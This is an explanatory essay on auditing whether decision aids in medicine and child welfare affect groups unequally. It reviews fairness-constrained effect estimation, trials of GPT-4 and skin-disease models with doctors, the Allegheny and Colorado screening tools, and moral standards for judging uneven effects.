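Leaving protected attributes out of a model used to audit an aid can hide the failure the auditor is looking for. Many organisations leave these attributes out of models that make decisions about people, but an auditor's model makes no such decisions.

Suppose doctors follow an aid's good advice for group A but misapply it for group B. On otherwise identical cases, the aid's effect is +10 points for A and −10 for B. If 80% of the cases belong to A, a model without the group attribute will predict 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points for everyone. Sorting cases by predicted effect would not separate the groups, because their predictions would be the same. An auditor could find the harm by estimating each group's effect directly, but only if somebody had recorded each case's group.

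In the scanner example, by contrast, the scanner explains the whole difference between groups, so a model without the group attribute could still predict the right effect for each patient. The auditor can't know in advance which situation applies.

Including the attribute doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Persson and colleagues ran a simulation with groups of 150 and 100 people, and included a group indicator in the data for several common learners, including causal forests and the doubly robust learner. The estimated average effects for the groups were still biased, in directions that varied between methods. A model that penalises complexity may drop the indicator, and training a separate model for each group leaves less data for each model.

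### Estimates forced to be fair

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, go further and constrain the estimates themselves. Their method looks for the function f that comes closest to the true effects while keeping unfairness within a chosen limit. With the simplest definition of fairness, the problem is to minimise

E[(Y(1) − Y(0) − f(X))²]

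subject to

|E[f(X) | G = A] − E[f(X) | G = B]| ≤ δ.

The average predicted effects for the two groups may then differ by at most δ.

Kim and Zubizarreta aim to choose whom to treat. In their motivating example, a treatment helps people with a positive value of some characteristic and harms the rest, and that characteristic tends to be higher in one group. Treating everyone who would benefit would mean treating about 84% of one group and 16% of the other, by our calculation from the stated distributions. Kim and Zubizarreta worry that such a rule could, for example, keep disadvantaged people from getting health care. They add a constraint that limits the disparity but reduces total benefit, and they derive bounds on the reduction.

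In an audit, the same constraint would hide the result. The effects in the hospital trial were +14 points for group A and −4 for group B. If group is the only characteristic in the model and δ is 6 points, the closest permitted estimates are +8 and +2, so the harm to group B appears as a benefit. With δ = 0, both estimates are +5.

Kim and Zubizarreta also allow a milder constraint, which compares the groups only among people who share characteristics the analyst considers legitimate. If the scanner is one of those characteristics, this constraint would leave the hospital's estimates unchanged, because the aid affects both groups equally on the same scanner, and the auditor would still see the loss to group B.

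In *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) argue that the right approach depends on whether a model makes decisions or informs a person who makes them. They imagine a programme that helps a linguistic minority less because it is not offered in their language. An official who learns this can have the programme translated. An algorithm that allocates places by predicted effect would exclude the minority, and a fairness constraint could prevent that.

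### Can these models mislead the people who read them?

Rehill and Biddle also doubt that officials can use complex models of treatment effects safely. People who don't understand how a model works may trust it too much, and cannot tell when its output is wrong. Analysts may be tempted to feed a large administrative dataset into a causal forest when they could have run an experiment. Such datasets often include variables that the treatment changed, and adjusting for them can bias the estimates.

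Rehill and Biddle also worry that a model built to find differences in effects, even if its estimates are accurate, may encourage officials to restrict a programme to the people who benefit most. Officials could then cut people off because of small differences, ignoring benefits of universal programmes that the model doesn't measure, such as less stigma for participants. Rehill and Biddle add that a small effect doesn't mean someone deserves less help, because the effect may be small due to another disadvantage.

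They concede that there is no evidence yet that these models have led officials to restrict programmes in this way. They infer the risk from research on how people defer to predictive algorithms. They are also alarmed by the idea of withholding available information from policymakers, and recommend careful modelling and better training instead.

Checking the results in bands answers part of the criticism about complexity, because officials can read a table of measured effects without understanding a causal forest, especially if the data come from a trial. But a reliable table can still lead to a bad decision. If the hospital's managers saw only that group B does four points worse with the aid, they might switch it off for that group. That would avoid the loss, but the 20% of the group's patients with scans from new scanners would miss a gain of 20 points.

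## What have studies in medicine and child welfare found?

Several studies have compared how decision aids used by doctors and child-protection workers affect different groups. The researchers chose the groups themselves, such as patients with light and dark skin, instead of using a model to find them.

The newest medical decision aids are language models, which give advice in ordinary sentences. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial of one such tool in Kenya. It was among the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and recommendations, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. The two medical experiments below measured only the quality of decisions.

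### The same chest pain in two patients

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with symptoms of a possible heart problem. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw a white male actor, and the other half saw a Black female actor reading the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they received advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and could change it. They did not know that the researchers were comparing patients.

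| Patient | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points (before rounding) |

Goh and colleagues tested whether the two gains differed and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.88). But the sample was small, with 25 physicians per patient. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.7 questions out of four, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, and the trial would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points.

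Physicians also made better decisions for the Black woman before the advice, and this gap remained afterward. An earlier study with the same videos had found a bias in the other direction. Goh and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. The experiment covers only one case and can't separate the effects of race, sex and the individual actors.

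Every physician got the advice, so the study compares their first answers with their second. Part of the gain could come from reconsidering the question, but that would bias the difference in gain between the patients only if reconsidering helped more for one of them.

For the first two questions, all the physicians read the same prepared text, so the advice was equally good for both patients and any uneven effect on those questions would have come from the physicians. In practice, a model may give different advice when it is given a patient's race or sex. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* audited newer models without any clinicians. When the prompt described a dental patient as female, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a slightly more favourable prognosis, by 0.043 of a step on a five-step scale, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly less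 favourable one. GPT-5.4 showed no such effect. Dentists might not react to shifts this small.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses and then saw a suggestion from an image-recognition model. The doctor could ignore the suggestion, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis.

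The basic version of the model recognised the eight main diseases in 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin, so an audit of the model alone would have found it fair. The table shows how the doctors' leading diagnoses changed when they used the model. The accuracy figures cover the eight main diseases, and the initial gaps cover all images.

| | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Initial gap (light minus dark) | Estimated change in the gap |
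|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 5 points | about +1 point |
| Primary-care doctors | 13% | 22% | 3 points | +5 points (p = 0.008) |

The primary-care doctors probably still made better diagnoses on dark skin with the aid than without it. About a third of the images showed dark skin, so an average gain of 9 points, with a 5-point difference between the gains on light and dark skin, would mean gains of roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark.

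Groh and colleagues found no significant change in the gap for dermatologists. However, when only the doctor's leading diagnosis counted, the change in the gap did not differ significantly between generalists and dermatologists (p = 0.227). It did differ when a correct diagnosis could appear anywhere on the doctor's list (p = 0.034), where the estimates imply that the gap widened by about 5 points for generalists and narrowed by about 3 for dermatologists.

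The model was about as accurate on dark skin as on light skin, so the wider gap among generalists probably came from how they used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues propose that a suggestion leads doctors to consider a disease they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. The experiment did not test this explanation, but another result fits it. Before they saw any suggestion, primary-care doctors who treated mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

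The doctors had only a photograph to work from. At a clinic, they could have asked about symptoms or looked at the rash under better light, which might have helped them reject bad suggestions.

A more recent study had a better result for dark skin. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a model built under a fairness constraint improved accuracy and reduced differences in diagnosis between skin tones. The study also suggests that people may be less likely to accept a model's output uncritically if they must commit to a first diagnosis before seeing it. The doctors in the 2024 experiment did commit first, and the generalists' gap between skin tones still grew. Requiring a first diagnosis may therefore reduce overreliance in general without making an aid equally useful for every group.

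### Hospital visits in the Colorado trial

The Colorado trial of a risk score for child-protection teams measured what happened to children as well as what the teams decided. Without the score, hospital visits linked to maltreatment were more common among Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food stamps. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score reduced harm in all four groups by more than it did among other children, narrowing the gaps by 50% to 80%.

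None of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong evidence for the four taken together (p < 0.01), but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a software command. They still write in their summary that hospital visits fell "especially among disadvantaged groups", which is a stronger claim than the tests support.

They also calculate which changes in the gaps are plausible, starting from the assumption that any change from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase is equally likely. They conclude that the data mostly rule out wider gaps by ethnicity, sex and income, but they are more cautious about race. Because the starting assumption adds little information, the calculation is largely another way of presenting the same uncertain estimates.

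The trial included only 170 Black children. In the control group, Black children with below-median risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, this gap almost disappeared. That change is very large, but it was estimated from groups as small as 23 children. Siblings share one decision, and the average report lists 2.24 children, so 23 children may represent only about ten decisions. Across all Black children in the trial, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

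Fewer investigations would be bad for these children if some of them were in danger. Grimon and Mills found no increase in harm among Black children with low scores, but their sample was too small to detect even a substantial increase.

If the gaps did narrow, it was probably because of how teams used the score. Teams who could see it investigated high-scoring children about as often as teams who couldn't, so they weren't just following the score. It mainly summarised a family's history with the agency. Judging from meeting notes, teams who had the score seem to have focused more on the new allegation and on what had changed in the family. For Black children with low scores, seeing the score may also have corrected teams' exaggerated impression of risk.

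### Before and after the Allegheny tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is a better place to study race because about half of its reports involve a Black child. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will enter foster care within two years, without using race as an input. For most reports with a score above 17, the tool recommends an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can override it. The tool plays no part in decisions on reports of abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

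*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare reports about Black and white children before and after the change. Each gap below is the rate for Black children minus the rate for white children, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Gap before | Change with the tool | Standard error |
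|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10.9 | −3.3 | 0.7 |
| Investigation, for similar reports with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 | 0.8 |
| Foster care within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 | 0.3 |
| Foster care, with abuse reports as a control group | 3.5 | −1.7 | 0.9 |

Each change is a difference in effects, so the study directly tested whether the tool affected the two groups differently. The first three rows assume that the gaps would have stayed the same without the tool. The last row, a triple difference, would also account for a county-wide equity programme, but its result is less certain (p ≈ 0.06).

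The gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool was introduced but grew again in later years. The reduction lasted among reports with scores of 18 or more, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. These reports usually trigger the default recommendation, which suggests that the default caused much of the reduction.

A county could also close a racial gap by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating white families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at two kinds of mistake. In a missed case, workers did not investigate a report and the child entered foster care within six months. An unneeded investigation is one that confirmed no allegation. The next table shows each kind as a share of all reports.

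| | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, white children | 1.50% | 1.17% | −0.33 | −22% |
| Missed cases, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% | −0.32 | −11% |
| Unneeded investigations, white children | 21.7% | 17.8% | −3.9 | −18% |
| Unneeded investigations, Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% | −4.6 | −18% |

In the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the number of missed cases per thousand reports fell equally for both groups. The researchers describe the fall as larger for white children, which is true only of the relative change. They tested whether mistakes became rarer within each group, but not whether the decrease differed between groups.

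These measures of mistakes are also rough. An investigation may lead to help for a family even if it confirms nothing, and foster care depends on the judgement of investigators and courts, who may themselves be biased. There is no control group for missed cases either, because the county investigates every report of abuse.

### Who narrowed the gap, the tool or the workers?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same tool and credited the workers with reducing racial disparities. The researchers compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. The percentages are shares of children whose reports led to an investigation.

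| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (2015–2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool (2016–2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Both papers report that the gap was smaller after the tool was introduced, but they disagree about which comparison matters. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers with and without the tool, and conclude that it limited human bias. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people limited the algorithm's disparities, based on a comparison between workers who had the tool and the tool alone. The choice of baseline also mattered for the chest X-ray system, which seemed to favour men or women depending on whether the baseline was the model or the experts.

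Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the second comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. Cheng and colleagues address a different concern, which is critics' worry that an agency might one day automate these decisions to save money. Their cutoff of 15 produces one of the largest gaps of any cutoff they tried, but the tool alone had a larger gap than the workers at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

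The researchers base their explanation for the workers' smaller gap on interviews and observation of 13 workers and supervisors, who described weighing the whole situation and allowing for information the tool could not take into account. These conversations took place in 2021, three years after the decisions in the data. Because of a technical fault, workers also saw wrong scores for some reports before December 2017. The analysis uses the corrected scores, so in some cases where workers seem to have disagreed with the tool, they may have agreed with the wrong score they saw.

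The table also shows that as the gap narrowed, investigations became more common for both groups, rising 9.3 points for Black children and 11.6 points for white children. A Black family was more likely to face an investigation after the tool was introduced than in the year and a half before. Whether the tool helped these families depends on whether being investigated brings them useful services or intrudes on their lives.

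The county commissioned an evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, which later writers have interpreted differently. Cheng and colleagues report that it found smaller racial gaps in investigations but possibly larger ones in accuracy. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention that accuracy improved mainly for white children, and that the evaluation had little statistical power because it followed cases for only 17 months. Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) emphasises that there were no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial or ethnic groups. However, an evaluation with so little power could have missed a real difference.

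Other critics object to the tool's design, whatever its effect on the racial gap. *The Devil is in the Details*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation, examines how technical choices in the tool can act as policy decisions. For example, workers see only the highest score among the children in a home. Reports about Black children tend to list more children, so this rule could raise Black families' scores even if each child's risk were the same. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by HRDAG, a group of data analysts who worked with the ACLU on the audit, objects that some of the tool's predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who can do nothing to remove those predictors.

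Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose in their paper that they built the Allegheny tool, still work with the county and have an interest in a data consulting company. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, but Grimon and Mills evaluated it.

### Model, human response or starting level?

None of these studies found that a gap between groups changed because the model was less accurate for one of them. The evidence more often points to how people used the advice.

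| Aid | Change in the gap | Test of the difference in effects | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 advice on chest pain | None detected | p = 0.88 | Similar response to the advice, so the initial gap remained |
| Skin disease model, generalists | Wider by 5 points | p = 0.008 | Human response |
| Skin disease model, specialists | No clear change | Not significant | Unclear |
| Colorado risk score | Harm gaps 50% to 80% smaller | Not significant | Human response, if the change is real |
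| Allegheny tool | Investigation gap smaller by 3.3 points | p < 0.01 | Default recommendation, acting on a large initial gap |

In Allegheny, some workers had much larger racial gaps in their decisions than others before the tool was introduced. Among the 29 workers who handled at least 20 reports both before and after its introduction, the gaps varied much less afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the tool reduced the most extreme gaps. Some of the earlier variation may have been chance, since 20 reports is a small sample for one worker.

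A default can also widen a racial gap. Kentucky's bail recommendation did so because judges in places with more Black defendants followed it less often. Kentucky judges could override the recommendation with a few words, while child welfare workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval, which may partly explain why the results differed.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. The link between experience and decisions did not differ detectably by the child's race. But even if every worker treated Black and white children alike, the tool would probably have more influence on decisions about families in a neighbourhood whose reports went mostly to the agency's newest staff.

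## When is an uneven effect unfair?

After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, missed cases fell by about three per thousand reports for both Black and white children, but they remained more than twice as common among reports about Black children. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether the result is fair, because that depends on which moral standard they apply.

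### Five standards and four aids

Suppose a hospital has 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and can choose one of four decision aids. A gain is a fall in the error rate, measured in percentage points.

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Gain for A | Gain for B | Wrong decisions among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20% | 30% | | | 220 |
| Aid 1 | 14% | 24% | +6 | +6 | 160 |
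| Aid 2 | 22% | 22% | −2 | +8 | 220 |
| Aid 3 | 8% | 32% | +12 | −2 | 128 |
| Aid 4 | 17% | 19% | +3 | +11 | 174 |

A hospital that wants equal gains would choose Aid 1. Group B's error rate would stay 10 points above group A's, even if that gap came from years of worse care. The gains are equal in percentage points but not in relative terms, since errors fall by 30% in group A and by 20% in group B.

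A hospital that wants equal final outcomes would choose Aid 2, which prevents 16 errors in group B and causes 16 in group A. The same standard would accept an aid that left both groups at 30% and helped nobody, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection to such a standard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a treatment that raises a patient's welfare from −0.4 to 0 without side effects but lowers it to −0.8 with them. The treatment is worth having only when the risk of side effects is below 50%. If a larger share of minority patients are above that level, a hospital that treats equal shares of both groups may treat minority patients it will probably hurt and refuse majority patients it would probably help.

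A rule that no group may end up worse off excludes Aid 2 and Aid 3, but it would allow an aid that gave all its benefit to group A. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* argues that health care organisations should go beyond doing no harm and use these systems to advance equity.

A hospital that gives priority to the worse-off group would choose Aid 4, because the higher of the two groups' error rates is 19% under that aid, lower than under any other. The philosopher John Rawls argued that social arrangements should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a principle that *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) uses to justify stronger support for a disadvantaged group. By this standard, an uneven effect can be good, as it would be in Colorado if the larger gains that Grimon and Mills estimated for disadvantaged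 children are real.

Aid 3 has the greatest total benefit, even though it makes decisions about group B worse. Choosing Aid 4 instead would prevent 26 errors in group B and allow 72 more in group A. To justify that choice by adding up harms, the hospital would have to consider an error in group B about 2.8 times as bad as one in group A. That could be reasonable, because the same decision may hurt people less if they have more resources or support. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) lets the harm of a decision vary between groups for this reason.

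The policy with the best total outcome today may not have the best one later. In the lending example of *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), repayment raises a borrower's credit score, default lowers it and rejection leaves it unchanged. Giving priority to the disadvantaged group can then reduce the lender's future costs, provided that the borrowers it barely accepts later cost less to serve, on average, than if it had rejected them. If they mostly default, the policy can backfire. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) cites earlier research in which too many loans to people who could not repay lowered a protected group's average credit score.

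### Harm inside a group that gains

Aid 1 makes neither group worse off, but it may still harm many individuals. Among 100 patients in group B, doctors make the correct decision for 70 without the aid and 76 with it. The aid may have corrected six errors and caused no new ones, or corrected 30 and caused 24. A trial would give the same averages either way.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the range of possibilities. If p₀ is the share of correct decisions without the aid and p₁ the share with it, then

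max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

The upper limit holds because the aid spoils a decision only if the decision would have been right without the aid and is wrong with it. For group B, the limits are 0 and 24%. If half of the decisions are right without an aid and half are right with it, the aid has no average effect. It may have changed nothing, or it may have helped half of the patients and harmed the other half. Kallus writes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

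Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose the 100 patients include 40 hard cases and 60 easy ones.

| | Patients | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 40 | 12 | 20 | 0 to 12 |
| Easy cases | 60 | 58 | 56 | 2 to 4 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 76 | 2 to 16 |

The aid must have harmed at least two patients and at most 16. These limits assume that the accuracy rates are exact, and rates estimated from a real trial would add sampling error. In a deferral system, an auditor who has both the model's and the human's answers can count the cases that deferral made worse.

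Suppose one decision aid helps six patients and harms none, while another helps 22 and harms 16. Someone who cares only about the total would be indifferent between them, since each helps six more patients than it harms. But many people think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, and they would prefer the aid that harms no one.

### Judging the results or the process

All five standards judge an aid by its results. Kasy (2024) argues for this approach in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* because most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare across and within groups.

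In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) make the consequentialist case that a policy is only as good as its outcomes. Their example is diabetes screening, which typically benefits patients whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. In US survey data on 18,000 people, that threshold would lead doctors to screen 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen both groups at the same rate, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have tests whose burdens outweigh the benefits, while some Asian patients would miss tests they need.

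Leaving race out of the risk model also hurts both groups. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they could expect to do them more harm than good. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* models doctors who care about both their patients and being paid for using AI. In this model, requiring an algorithm to be equally accurate for everyone distorts doctors' decisions about when to use it, and can also harm disadvantaged patients.

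People who judge the process can accept these numbers and still object. They may believe it is wrong to base a decision about a person on race, whatever the result. They may also worry that using race in medicine encourages false beliefs about innate differences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably give these concerns more weight than the health benefits, but ask that people acknowledge the benefits they would give up. The worry about false beliefs is a prediction about results, so a consequentialist can count it too.

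Another process argument concerns whether officials care equally about everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a proposal by Babic and Johnson King to compare each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a court tolerates five needless detentions to prevent one offence in group B but only two in group A, it seems to value the liberty of group B less. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in this ratio as initial evidence of unfairness, not proof. They are right to be cautious, because the ratio can differ even if officials weigh the two mistakes the same way for everyone. With a single threshold of 1.5%, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, only because the groups have different risks.

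Rules about process are also quicker to check. An auditor can find out which information an aid uses before anyone relies on it, but measuring the aid's effect on a small group may take years.

Judging by results requires somebody to decide how much each result is worth. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Learning to Be Fair*, suggest that policymakers state their preferences openly and then search for the policy that best satisfies them. They consider free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and end up in jail. The value of a policy is

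U = (average value of the results) − Σ λ_g |c_g − c|,

where c_g is average spending per person in group g, c is average spending overall, and λ_g is how much the policymaker minds a difference between them. The sum covers all the groups. In a simulation with records from Santa Clara County, California, a policy that bought as many court appearances as possible with $80,000 spent $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tended to live farther from the court. A larger λ would move money towards the Vietnamese clients at the cost of some appearances.

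They also simulated two groups that missed court equally often, one of which benefited less from a ride. The policy that maximized court appearances gave that group few rides, while spending equally on both groups resulted in many fewer appearances. Their hypothetical policymaker preferred a policy between these two. Giving rides to the same share of those who would benefit in each group also led to a different allocation from the one the policymaker wanted.

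In a poll for *Designing equitable algorithms*, 144 Americans chose between policies that differed in how many Black and white people they kept out of jail. One kept out 730 people, 220 Black and 510 white. Another kept out 710, with 355 from each group. The even split was the most popular option, and only 19% chose the policy with the highest total.

Critics can object that a majority might set λ at zero and ignore a minority's interests, which rules about fair treatment are meant to prevent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider polls only one input, and admit that there is no general way to decide whose preferences should count. But a fixed rule, such as requiring equal shares of rides, also involves a choice about how many court appearances to give up for equality, and it leaves that number unstated.

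### Whom to compare

Under the diabetes policy, doctors screen everyone whose risk is above 1.5%, which amounts to 93% of one group and 76% of the other. The policy would look unfair if we compared whole groups, but fair if we compared people at equal risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brian Hedden's argument that fairness requires calibration within each group. Treating people with equal scores equally is easier to defend if the scores are calibrated in this way. Calibration can fail when the records are biased. A model trained to predict diagnosed diabetes will underestimate the diabetes risk of people who rarely see a doctor. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that such a model underestimated risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

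Even when risk scores are accurate, fairness may require ignoring differences in risk. Airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers are more likely to carry something forbidden, and many people would think it unfair to search only the bags of riskier passengers.

Risk also differs from benefit. The people most likely to miss court may miss it even with a free ride, so someone at lower risk could have a stronger claim to one. This is a reason to compare people who would benefit, much as principal fairness compares people who would respond the same way to a judge's decision.

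Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, studied this comparison for programmes that only some people receive. They call someone a responder if the programme would turn a bad result into a good one. They define the true positive rate as the share of a group's responders who get the programme. They proved that even a randomized trial is generally not enough to calculate this rate or its difference between groups, because nobody knows who the responders are.

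An extra assumption, monotone response, solves the problem. It means that the programme never harms anyone, or Y(1) ≥ Y(0). The average effect then equals the share of responders, so for each group

true positive rate = (share who get it) × (average effect on them) / (average effect on the whole group).

The next table applies this to a hypothetical hospital that can use an aid for only some patients. A trial has measured the aid's effect on both the patients who would get it and those who would not.

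| | Share who get the aid | Effect on them | Effect on the rest | Responders reached, if the aid harms nobody | Responders reached, if it may harm up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | +16 points | +4 points | 80% | 53% to 87% |
| Group B | 40% | +15 points | +5 points | 67% | 40% to 77% |

Of every 100 patients in group B, 40 get the aid. If the aid harms nobody, it helps 6 of those 40 and would help 3 of the other 60, so the hospital reaches 6 of 9 responders. If the aid harms 4 of the 40, it must help 10 of them to produce the same average effect, and the hospital reaches 10 of 13 responders. If it instead harms none of the 40 but would harm 6 of the other 60, it must be able to help 9 of those 60 to keep their average effect the same, and the hospital reaches only 6 of 15 responders.

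If we assume monotone response, the hospital reaches responders in group A 13 percentage points more often than responders in group B. Without that assumption, the difference could be anywhere from 24 points in favour of group B to 47 points in favour of group A.

Kallus and Zhou defend the assumption for benefits such as job training, which usually help or do nothing. The assumption is much less plausible for a decision aid, because bad advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. An auditor should therefore report the range as well as the single figure.

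One test of the method used a French trial of job counselling with about 7,950 jobseekers, in which a public programme raised employment by 2.3 percentage points. The test simulated a policy of giving places to the people with the largest predicted benefit. Responders aged 26 or over were up to 10 percentage points less likely to get a place than younger responders, with little or no difference by nationality or sex. The ranges were wide because so few people responded to the programme.

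### Does the cause of the difference matter?

A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much whether the cause is poor data or a careless doctor. But the cause can affect whether the patient's group has grounds for complaint, and against whom.

An uneven effect caused by poor training data often gives people a strong reason to complain, because the developer could have collected more data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, probably because the training data contained too little speech from Black speakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They consider this especially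 serious if the lower accuracy results from past injustice, because using the model then reinforces that injustice.

Philosophers disagree about why past injustice matters. Deborah Hellman argues that a decision can wrong people by compounding an injustice they have already suffered. An essay in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) questions this and puts more weight on whether a decision procedure will sustain unequal status and opportunity in the future. On that view, a hospital would have reason to fix a decision aid that keeps a group disadvantaged, even if nobody could trace the aid's poor data to a past wrong.

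Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that the final decision, which the doctor and the algorithm produce together, is what matters morally. A developer could claim that an algorithm is fair because its advice is equally good for both groups, but on this view the decisions could still be unfair if doctors ignore the advice for group B. Grote and Keeling defend algorithms that are more accurate for disadvantaged patients, which would fail the usual fairness tests, as long as the final decisions are fair. Better advice about group B could then partly make up for doctors' unequal use of it. If doctors went on ignoring the advice, improving it would do little, and the hospital would have to change how they use it.

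A group may also gain less because decisions about its members were already good. If errors fall from 30% to 20% in group A and from 12% to 10% in group B, group B gains less but still has better care, which is hard to see as unfair to group B. In the earlier scan aid example, however, group B's errors rose from 15% to 20%, the same rate as group A's. Group B's patients can complain without comparing themselves to group A, because the hospital made their care worse after showing that it could do better.

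The cause may also lie outside the programme. Kallus and Zhou imagine job training that helps one racial group less. If employers discriminate against that group, the smaller benefit reflects an injustice. If more of its members lack the skills for the jobs they want, rather than needing help with their search, the difference may be less troubling. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) shows how to split a difference in benefit into parts that come directly from the protected attribute, indirectly through other characteristics, and from factors associated with both the attribute and the benefit. Kallus and Zhou warn that the necessary information can be burdensome to collect and that it can be hard to decide which causes to include in the analysis.

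### Unequal access and unequal benefit

A group can benefit less from an aid because fewer of its members get it or because it helps them less. Suppose an aid improves accuracy by 10 points for everyone, but 80% of group A's patients and 40% of group B's attend a clinic that has it. Group A gains 8 points overall and group B gains 4. These overall gains would be the same if every clinic had the aid and it improved accuracy by 8 points for group A and 4 for group B. In the first case, installing the aid in more clinics would close the gap. In the second, every clinic already has it, so closing the gap requires improving the aid or the way doctors use it.

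Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, illustrate the difference between equal access and equal benefit with an imaginary campaign in which Amazon offers new subscribers a coupon for its grocery chain. Sending the coupon to equal shares of Black and white customers would give both groups equal access. But if the chain has few shops in Black neighbourhoods, fewer Black customers would find the coupon useful.

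*Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2020) measures inequality in access by comparing how often people from different groups get a treatment when their other characteristics are similar. It measures inequality in outcomes by comparing the groups' average results once the treatment has been given out. A lottery for scarce vaccines would give everyone equal access, but a group with a higher death rate would still die more often. The paper finds that favouring a protected group can reduce the gap in outcomes and raise the total benefit if that group responds more strongly to the treatment. In the simulation of free rides, by contrast, the group that policymakers wanted to help responded less, so favouring it reduced the total benefit.

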